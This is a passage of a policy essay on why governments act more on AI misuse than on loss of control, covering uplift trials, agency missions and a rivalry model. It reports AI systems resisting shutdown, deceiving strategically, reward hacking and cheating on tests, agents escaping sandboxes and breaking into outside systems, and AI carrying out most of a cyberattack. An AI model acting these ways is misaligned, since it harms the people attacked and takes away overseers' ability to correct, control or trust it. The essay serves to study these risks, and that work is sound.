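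Gupta and colleagues ran a larger trial using an Amazon model before its release. The 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then added protective training and filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift. Such before-and-after checks make misuse risks attractive to address for officials who want measurable results.

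The newest trial, from November 2026, compares two models instead of comparing AI with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of whether the company's Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival model, in planning the reconstruction of a virus. Beam helped less, but the difference was not statistically significant and the test covered only one pathogen. This kind of comparison shows how much one more release would add to the risk. If every developer used only this test, each new model could pass by being only slightly more helpful to attackers than the last, while the total help available to them kept growing.

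Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial, according to METR. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it thought the model still fell short of the threshold for designing novel weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more tests with human participants.

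### Cyberattacks have real victims but few controls

For hacking, the best evidence comes from actual attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work.

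These cases show that attackers use AI and that AI can do much of the work in an attack. They don't show how much of the damage would have happened anyway, because there was no comparison group of equally motivated hackers without AI. The figures also come from the company whose product the attackers used. For more ordinary crimes, such as fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues found that the harm is well documented but systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited.

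The claim that misuse has been demonstrated is strongest for cybercrime. In biology, researchers have shown that AI can help novices with written and computer-based work, but not that it significantly affects whether they can complete the laboratory work. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI.

### How researchers graded the evidence on loss of control

The most systematic review of the evidence on loss of control came out in October 2026. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of AI models released up to mid-2025. They looked for eight properties that could help a system escape control, and graded each study on three questions:

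- **Construct validity:** does the test really measure the property?
- **Content validity:** does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the test?

Three of the authors independently answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer was used. A study's evidence was rated "speculative" if any of these majority answers was "insufficient". Otherwise, it was rated "highly plausible" if at least two were "reasonable" and "weakly plausible" if fewer were. For studies that found against the property, the last two ratings were "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible" instead.

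One study, for example, put 16 models in a fictional crisis in which they faced shutdown. Models did act to preserve themselves, but the scenario left them no harmless way to protect their goals, and some reasoned about their organisation's interests rather than their own survival. The study also tested only sudden emergencies, not slower strategies such as gathering resources. The reviewers advised caution on all three questions, so the study counted as weakly plausible evidence of self-preservation.

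Some of the studies covered more than one property, which made 25 assessments in all.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments for and against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning an unintended goal that fits the training but not later use | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
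| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards behaviour | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

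The authors rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This label grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it means neither "unlikely" nor "quite likely". A risk with a one-in-a-million chance and a risk with a one-in-ten chance could both be rated "weakly plausible" if the studies of each were equally limited.

The grades depend partly on judgement. All three reviewers agreed on only 60% of their scores, although nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades. With stricter scoring, strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible. With more generous scoring, both strategic deception and agency would rise to highly plausible. The choice of studies probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the reviewers favoured influential studies, and striking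 results attract more attention than null ones.

The review's age has the opposite effect. Its best-designed study found in 2025 that models had little situational awareness, but when AISI later examined GPT-6.2 Astra, the model usually suspected it was being tested. Suspecting a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it is the most important part for judging whether other tests are reliable. The studies also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

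### Expert disagreement about the likelihood

Nobody has a measured probability to replace these labels. Bengio and colleagues report that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough, or severe enough, to need attention now. Experts agree more about the present. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant ways.

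The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 10%. It asked others about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%, although the broader question should have produced an answer at least as high. The answers vary too much with the wording to be a basis for setting a budget, but they do show that concern about the risk extends beyond a few eccentrics.

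Much of the disagreement is about the future, so more tests of current models can settle only part of it. Experts may accept every result in the table and still disagree about how quickly AI will improve, whether training will give it goals its developers did not intend, and whether companies would notice in time.

### Whether one standard of evidence is fair to both risks

Uuk and colleagues argue that demanding equally good evidence for both risks would favour action on misuse, because strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to gather responsibly. To show convincingly that a model would copy itself out of a company and resist efforts to stop it, researchers would have to give it a realistic chance to do so. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people could fully observe loss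 of control only after it had happened, when it might be too late to reverse.

Misuse research also has limits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can carry out the attack plans in their trial, so the judges had to estimate whether the plans would work. But misuse researchers can break an attack into steps and test many of them with harmless substitutes. They can also be fairly confident that a novice who fails is not pretending. By contrast, an AI model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so reassuring results about its intentions are less convincing.

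An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and it has a test that would detect a real danger 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to 5%. If the test would detect a real danger only 10% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 19%. A lack of strong evidence is therefore reassuring about misuse to the extent that the tests for it are good, and much less reassuring about loss of control.

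Better tests could narrow this difference. Huang and colleagues combined 29 evaluations of motives, abilities and resistance to oversight into one score, and compared it with how 13 models behaved in 400 simulated scenarios. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (a perfect match would be 1). Regulators could use such a score to decide which models to examine first, but nobody knows how well the simulations match real deployments.

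### Whether any feared disaster could claim the same exemption

Critics could object that if loss of control deserves a lower standard of evidence because good evidence is unavailable, so might any other catastrophe that people fear, such as an alien invasion. Governments cannot fund a programme against every disaster that nobody can rule out.

Physicists faced a version of this problem before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and nobody could test this safely by running the machine. Physicists looked instead at cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and other bodies in space with even more energy for billions of years, and those bodies are still there. The lack of a direct experiment did not excuse anyone from looking for indirect evidence, which in this case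 was reassuring.

By the same standard, the case for loss of control is stronger than the case for the black hole. Researchers have observed several of the steps towards loss of control separately, at least in artificial settings. The claim can also be tested, since some of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded produced evidence against it. There is no reassuring equivalent of the cosmic rays, because the world has no long record of highly capable AI.

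The objection still has some force. Uuk and colleagues write that weak findings in current systems don't disprove the theoretical arguments, because the danger may appear only in more capable systems. That may be true, but someone could say it after any reassuring result. Uuk and colleagues also cite critics who compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers attributed too much human-like understanding to the animals.

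A reasonable compromise is to let weaker evidence justify cheap measures, but to require much stronger evidence for expensive ones, such as a long halt to AI development. Uuk and colleagues warn against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence, and recommend independent testing, incident reporting and more realistic evaluations. These measures would be useful even if the fear of losing control turned out to be mistaken, because they would help to show that it was.

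### Two rules for ranking the risks

A simple example shows how much depends on the rule a government uses. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Loss of control | Between 0.001% and 1% | 1 billion | Between 10,000 and 10 million |

One rule is to rank risks by expected loss, the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Loss of control then ranks above misuse across the whole range of estimates, since even the lowest gives an expected loss five times that of misuse. Misuse would rank first only if the probability of loss of control were below two in a million. Officials who used this rule would not need to settle the experts' disagreement, as long as they trusted the bottom of the range.

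That trust is the weak point, because nobody has measured either the 0.001% or the 1%, and people are poor at telling a chance of one in 100,000 from one in 100 million. When the guess is multiplied by a billion deaths, a small error can decide the ranking. The rule also rewards exaggeration. Anyone who persuaded officials that a risk had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people would have it counted as 8,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as misuse.

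Expected loss also doesn't measure whether spending would help. If a programme cut the misuse risk by 10%, it would save 200 expected lives a year. To match that, a programme with the same cost would have to cut the risk of loss of control by 2% if the lowest estimate is right, but by only 0.002% if the highest is. A government might reasonably choose the misuse programme if it knew that DNA screening worked but didn't know whether any alignment research would.

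The other rule is to rank only risks whose probability someone has measured. This rule excludes loss of control, whether its true probability is 0.001% or 1%, because it mistakenly treats an unknown probability as zero. A government that followed it could not respond to a new kind of catastrophe until it had happened, which would be too late if the catastrophe were irreversible.

Applied consistently, the rule would also exclude the misuse risk in the example. An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people with a task. It cannot produce a figure like 2% a year, because the yearly risk also depends on how many people want to attack, how many of them could get the materials, and how often the police would stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial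 would go with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That is an informed judgement about biology, but like the AI researchers' answers about losing control, it is not a measured probability.

Governments have not applied the stricter rule to biology. President Biden's October 2023 order called for DNA screening when none of the trials described above had reported results. Gupta and colleagues mention one of the few human studies published by then, a classroom exercise without a comparison group. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies likewise strengthened their models' safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Officials had older reasons to want DNA screening, and it is much cheaper than restricting AI development. Even so, they acted on a plausible mechanism and expert concern without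 waiting for a demonstration. Differences in the evidence can therefore explain much of the attention to hacking, but they cannot fully explain why governments did so much more about biological misuse than about loss of control.

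## The view that misuse fits agencies' existing missions

Another explanation for the gap is that governments already had agencies to deal with germs, hackers and nuclear weapons, but none to deal with AI systems that escape human control. This would help explain why officials acted on biological risks before they had good evidence. It accounts well for which risks American agencies look for in AI models, but less well for why no agency has become responsible for loss of control, since presidents and legislators can create or redirect agencies when they want to.

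### Allison and Wilson on how agencies behave

Much of the theory comes from two American political scientists. Graham Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, first in a 1969 article and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He objected to explaining a government's actions as though one person had weighed the options and chosen the best, and offered two other models.

His model of organisational routine treats a government as a collection of organisations that mostly do what they have already trained to do. In Cuba, Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in the same pattern they used at home and barely camouflaged them, which helped American analysts recognise the sites in aerial photographs. Habit would explain why the crews did this even though their government wanted secrecy.

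In Allison's model of bureaucratic politics, decisions result from bargaining between officials, whose views depend largely on the jobs they hold. An official who runs a biodefence programme will argue for biodefence. If no official is responsible for a risk, nobody has a professional reason to argue for action on it.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson explained why agencies neglect some of their duties. An agency's staff tend to share an idea of its core task, and work outside that task gets less money, energy and prestige. American diplomats, for instance, saw their job as dealing with foreign governments, and the State Department long treated embassy security as a sideline. Wilson also argued that agency heads guard their autonomy, so they often turn down tasks that would blur their mission. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, where bribes might have tempted his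 agents.

Together these ideas imply that a new risk will get attention fastest when an agency already has staff who understand it, clearance to see the relevant secrets, a budget for the work and the legal power to act. If a test shows that an AI model can help design a nuclear weapon, the Energy Department can pass the result to weapons scientists it already employs. But someone would first have to decide which agency should handle a test showing that a model hides its reasoning from its developer.

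Officials may also have a sensible reason to start with familiar risks. Only people with clearance can check a model's answers against secret bomb designs, so the government has to do that work itself. Tests of whether a model evades restrictions depend more on access to the model and its developer's records than on secret information.

### Who handles which risk in the United States

The best guide to which US agencies are responsible for AI risks is the membership of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding agencies and the risks separately, so the pairing of agencies with risks below is an inference from what each agency normally does.

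| Risk | Founding members with the closest mission | What they already had |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories | Weapons scientists with clearance |
| Biological | National Institutes of Health, with Defense and Homeland Security | Biologists, research grants and biodefence programmes |
| Chemical | Defense and Homeland Security | Chemical defence programmes |
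| Cyber | National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Knowledge of foreign hackers and duties to defend networks |
| Critical infrastructure | CISA | Contacts with the companies that run it |
| Conventional military | Defense Department | Weapons testing |
| Loss of control | None | |

Even misuse is an imperfect fit, because the National Institutes of Health mainly funds and conducts medical research. The announcement also ends its list of risks with "and more", which leaves room for loss of control. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. A presentation from March, NIST (2026), states that the taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". It is less obvious which agency would use a finding about deceptive AI.

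If an AI agent escaped and broke into a hospital's network, CISA could help the hospital, the FBI could investigate the intrusion and the NSA could study the model's hacking skills. None of them would have the job of finding out why the agent did it or deciding whether its developer could keep running it. CAISI could study the agent's behaviour, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

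The NSA has been quick to take on AI work that resembles what it already does. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency took a key role in the voluntary programme for testing models.

Lawmakers who want action on loss of control have also looked for an existing agency to take it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that might require the Energy Department to evaluate loss-of-control incidents (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). The bill defines loss of control very broadly, including systems that operate beyond their intended scope as well as those that subvert attempts to shut them down. The Energy Department is not an obvious choice for this work, but it has supercomputers, secure laboratories and long experience with dangerous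 technology.

The two senators who wrote to the White House in October 2026 made a similar proposal. CyberScoop reports that they want CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models for sandbox evasion and other autonomous rule-breaking, alongside cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also want security standards for the environments in which companies develop and test AI. These measures would treat part of the loss-of-control problem as computer security, a field several agencies already understand.

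### The testing centre's three names

| Name | In use from | Risks named in its plan or remit |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Potential and emerging risks |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 12, 2026 | The same as in 2025 |

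Vice President Harris announced the original institute in November 2023 (NIST, 2024). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the institute's May 2024 plan included testing advanced models for "potential and emerging risks". That description was broad enough to include loss of control.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick narrowed the institute's focus when he renamed it in June 2025. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the renamed centre as industry's main contact in government and tasks it with evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". The statement's list of example risks is not exhaustive, but every example falls within the work of an established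 security agency.

The list matches the agencies' existing responsibilities better than the strength of the evidence. Although "demonstrable" suggests that the risks were chosen based on evidence, Lutnick included biosecurity before the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices had produced any results.

The centre also has to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Some of the same methods could reveal whether an American model was deceiving its own developer, but the remit does not mention that possibility. Unlike deception arranged by a foreign government, deception that nobody planned is not a familiar security problem.

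The latest name, CAISSI, came from a change in official vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must use the new term in official communications. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the order as part of an effort to change how people talk about AI. The press was using the name CAISSI within two weeks.

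NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the renamed center almost word for word the same remit as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It lists the same three examples of demonstrable risks and does not mention loss of control, although AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the centre. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. The centre lost two directors in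 the same period, one within days of his appointment, ABC News reports. According to Allison's theory of bureaucratic politics, hacking should receive attention under this arrangement, because one of the two supervisors is responsible for cybersecurity and neither has a comparable responsibility for loss of control.

### Describing loss of control in familiar terms

Some advocates have responded by describing loss of control as a problem that agencies already know how to handle. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Kelly previously worked for the FBI and the National Security Council. They adapted "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. It works roughly like this:

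1. Analysts list behaviours that could signal loss of control. The seven in the report are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and a gradual drift away from intended behaviour.
2. They look for documented cases of each behaviour.
3. They set a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that the behaviours have appeared only in research, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 5 means that controls have failed and harm is widespread.
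4. Companies and governments strengthen their safeguards as the level rises.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. Their method lets officials prepare without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. It could also help inform policymakers, since the institute's discussions and two crisis exercises suggested that they knew little about loss of control.

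Companies could also treat advanced models as insider risks, like powerful employees who might make mistakes or secretly work for someone else.

Both comparisons leave out important parts of the problem. Military warning works partly because an army is hard to hide. A model that conceals its aims may leave few signs, so a low warning level could mean that AI systems are behaving well or that they are hiding bad behaviour. Analysts using the method treat concealment as a danger sign, but they can record only the concealment they detect. An intelligence agency can also warn an army that is ready to respond, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model do what its developers intend.

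Treating a model as an insider encourages useful precautions, such as limiting its access, recording its actions and making sure someone can stop it. But the threat of dismissal or prison can deter a dishonest employee, and one employee's dishonesty does not usually spread to everyone else, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of a model with the same flaw. Security precautions also reveal little about how the flaw arose in training or how to prevent it.

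Neither approach deals well with passive loss of control. The seven warning signs all concern the AI system's behaviour, so they may not appear if a system does exactly what people ask while those people forget how to manage without it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually as models gain influence over decisions, but measuring that would require studying the people and institutions that depend on AI.

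CAISI has more successfully fitted research relevant to misalignment into its existing mission. The March 2026 presentation describes its research on AI agents that cheat in tests to get higher scores. Such cheating makes measurements unreliable, and measurement is NIST's core task, so the centre could study it without a new mandate. The research is relevant to misalignment because it shows AI systems exploiting loopholes instead of doing what people wanted. But a measurement agency might be satisfied once its scores were reliable, while an alignment researcher would want to know whether the same tendency appeared outside tests.

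### Whether poor fit is a cause or a symptom

Governments create agencies when they care enough about a problem. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the agency hired tens of thousands of airport screeners within a year. In 2002 Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security. Britain and the United States took only months to found their AI institutes in 2023. The lack of an American agency for loss of control may therefore be a result of the issue's low priority rather than the cause of it.

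The creation of the Department of Homeland Security only partly supports this objection. Congress acted after attacks that had killed nearly 3,000 people, and it built the department mostly from existing organisations. Old and new missions also continued to compete. The department absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which responds to natural disasters, and critics blamed the focus on terrorism for its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. An agency for loss of control could similarly become preoccupied with hacking if it recruited mostly from cyber defence.

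A different objection is that Lutnick changed the American institute's focus without changing its staff's skills. If skills determined priorities, a new commerce secretary should have made little difference. Allison's bureaucratic politics model explains this case better than his organisational routine model, because the people with authority over the institute had changed.

However, the shift was smaller than the new name implied. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". The Biden administration had also left loss of control off the taskforce's list of risks, six months after its officials endorsed a detailed warning about it in Seoul. The gap therefore existed before Trump returned to office, under a government that was more willing to discuss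 the risk.

Politics can also keep an agency out of AI policy even when its mission fits. CISA is the civilian agency with the clearest responsibility for protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. Despite CISA's experience and legal duties, the White House, which had already tried to cut the agency's budget, left it out of the new AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

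## The view that rivalry between states favours action on misuse

Even a government with a suitable agency might neglect loss of control for fear of falling behind another country. Defending against misuse mostly leaves a state's lead in AI intact. If the United States screens DNA orders and repairs its hospitals' software, it becomes safer whatever China does, and its AI companies can carry on as before. Preventing loss of control might mean slowing those companies down, for instance by delaying a model's release until its developer understood why it had deceived testers. If Chinese companies did not slow down too, the United States would lose part of its lead and still face the danger from Chinese systems.

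Misuse also involves human enemies, such as terrorists and foreign hackers, whom officials know how to respond to. Loss of control might instead begin at a company that the government regards as a national asset.

American defence officials have been open about the trade-off between speed and alignment. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from an American security think tank, quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, in which the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President Vance gave a similar reason in 2025 for doubting that the United States could pause. Such statements are good evidence that officials think about rivalry, but weaker evidence that it drives policy, because China is also a convenient argument for anyone who opposes regulation for other reasons, including AI companies.

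### A model with two states

A simple model with invented numbers shows why two governments might treat misuse and loss of control differently even if they understood both risks perfectly. Suppose a state can spend 1 unit guarding against misuse and avoid a loss of 3 units at home. Each state then gains 2 units by guarding, whatever the other does, so both guard.

For loss of control, each state chooses between caution and racing:

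- Caution costs a state 1.
- If only one state races, 3 units of wealth and power shift to it from the cautious state.
- Each state that races adds an expected loss, L, to both states, because an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at a border.

If L is 2, a state can expect these results:

| | Other state is cautious | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state is cautious | −1 | −6 |
| This state races | +1 | −4 |

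A cautious state facing a racer ends up with −6, because it loses 1 through its own caution, 3 to the racer and 2 through the risk the racer creates. A lone racer gains 3 and loses 2 through its own risk, which leaves +1. Racing is better by 2 whatever the other state does, so both race and end up with −4 each. If both had been cautious, each would have had −1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because each state would do better by breaking its promise.

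The outcome changes if the states expect a larger loss. A state that races avoids the loss of 1 that comes with caution. It also either takes 3 from a cautious rival or avoids losing 3 to a racing one, so it gains 4 in total. But it also brings an extra loss, L, on itself. Racing is therefore the better choice if L is below 4, and caution is better if L is above 4. If L is 5, for example, a state facing a cautious rival gets −2 from racing and −1 from caution. Against a racing rival, it gets −10 from racing and −9 from caution.

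If L is below 0.5, both states are better off racing than being cautious together. Rivalry therefore prevents useful action only when L is between 0.5 and 4, where the danger is large enough to justify joint caution but too small to make either state cautious on its own.

L, the expected loss that each racer causes each state, depends on what leaders believe about the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each state 100 units. If leaders think each racer adds 2 percentage points to its probability, L is 2 and they race. If they think each adds 5, L is 5 and even a selfish leader chooses caution without a treaty. Expert estimates of the likelihood of losing control differ by much more than 3 percentage points, so rivalry can explain inaction only when combined with an assumption about how large leaders think the risk is.

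Leaders who dread defeat will accept more risk. In their proposal *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. The model gives a similar result if the loss from defeat is 30 instead of 3, because L must then exceed 31 before caution is the better choice. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this tolerance for risk with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of that at three in a million.

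The model also gives too optimistic a result if one racer is enough to cause the whole disaster. Suppose that both states lose 10 as soon as either races, and that a second racer adds nothing. A state then does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious, since it loses 1 instead of 7, but better to race if its rival races, since it loses 10 instead of 14. A badly frightened government might therefore race because it thinks its own restraint would make no difference. But it would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped too, so a verified agreement would be worth much more than in the original version.

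### Securitisation and Sears's explanation

The theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, describes how leaders come to see something as a threat to survival. An influential speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value and calls for measures that normal politics would not allow. The issue is securitised if the audience accepts this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many Americans accepted surveillance that they would probably have rejected a year earlier. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that securitising an issue shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the threat was real.

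Speakers usually ask for protection of the nation, but they can also ask for protection of humanity, which Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritisation. When AI is presented as a danger to the nation, the threat is a rival's progress and the obvious response is to build faster, whereas presenting it as a danger to humanity makes the technology itself the threat, and the obvious response is for rivals to restrain themselves together.

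Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked in his doctoral thesis why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. Its abstract, reprinted in the memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes three case studies: attempts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). Sears examined how the great powers framed each threat, and proposed three influences on which framing wins:

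- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- which groups within a country can sway its government, and what those groups want;
- what political leaders believe about the threats.

Sears's main finding was that success depends on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers decide between them whether a threat counts as a threat to everyone. He argued that when they think mainly about national security, their fear of "the Other" outweighs their fear of the shared danger. The two-state model includes the same comparison, between L and the 4 units that a state gains by racing.

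In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Each side's proposal required the other to accept a period of weakness, and the talks failed.

Leaders' beliefs contributed to that failure. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article, develops Sears's argument using the history of the bomb. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, which had become hard to give up. If AI follows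 the same pattern, rivalry will matter most while the danger is still disputed.

Sears's finding rests on few cases, and people can disagree about which were successes. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a fellow researcher (Belfield, 2023), lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats that Sears thought the great powers had agreed to treat as existential. It lists climate change, biodiversity loss and AI among those on which he thought they had not agreed. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Agreement between great powers is also close to the outcome Sears wanted to explain. The three underlying influences are therefore the more informative part of his theory, because someone could in principle observe them before knowing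 how a negotiation ended.

Rivalry may not be necessary for such failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare the atomic talks of the 1940s with the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They argue that a system of sovereign states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as lasting conditions instead of emergencies. The climate negotiations took place as the Cold War was ending, when rivalry between the great powers was unusually weak. They still produced a treaty without binding emissions cuts.

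### Who describes AI as a national threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these framings in 25 American texts on AI by government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. The contrast between two official documents was large:

| Theme | National Security Commission on AI, report | President Biden's AI order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
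| Military uses | 10.7% of labels | 1.6% |
| Regulation | 3.3% of labels | 20.3% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. By contrast, most of the texts by scientific and technical groups described AI as a danger to humanity.

This is some evidence that rivalry shapes official thinking, but it also fits the explanation based on agencies' missions. A national security commission would discuss China and military uses even if its members were equally worried about loss of control. The study covers 25 texts from one country, so it can't separate the two explanations or show how Chinese officials frame the issue.

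One of the texts was *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely discussed essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research, which could quickly lead to superintelligence. He saw superintelligence as a matter of national security and thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as national securitisation. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world", but he cast the United States as its representative and China as the main threat.

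Sears's theory suggests that such an argument could help to create the race it describes. Leaders who believe that their nation's survival depends on reaching superintelligence first will find it hard to justify pausing or sharing safety information with their rival. China's leaders would have more reason to race too if they heard this argument. If they expected to lose, they might attack American data centres before the United States reached superintelligence.

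Aschenbrenner answered that a lead would give a country time to work on safety. It could spend six months making its systems safe if it was two years ahead, but not if it was only two months ahead. This advantage depends on leaders being willing to use it. Officials who had spent years treating every month of the lead as vital would have to choose to give some of it up. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb, and continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one.

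Critics of Aschenbrenner's approach also need to show that China would agree to avoid a race and that others could check whether it was complying. The dangers of a race do not show either. If China would not agree, an American government that refused to race would still face the risk from Chinese systems, with less influence over how China developed them.

Presenting AI as a threat to humanity could give governments an excuse for mass surveillance or for silencing opponents. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies made in humanity's name would protect it or simply extend some states' power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage continuously than as an emergency. They point out that governments already make drug and aircraft companies report safety information without declaring a threat to survival. Similar rules for AI developers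 would address part of the loss-of-control risk without leaders first having to agree that humanity is in danger.

### Using rivalry to restrain a race

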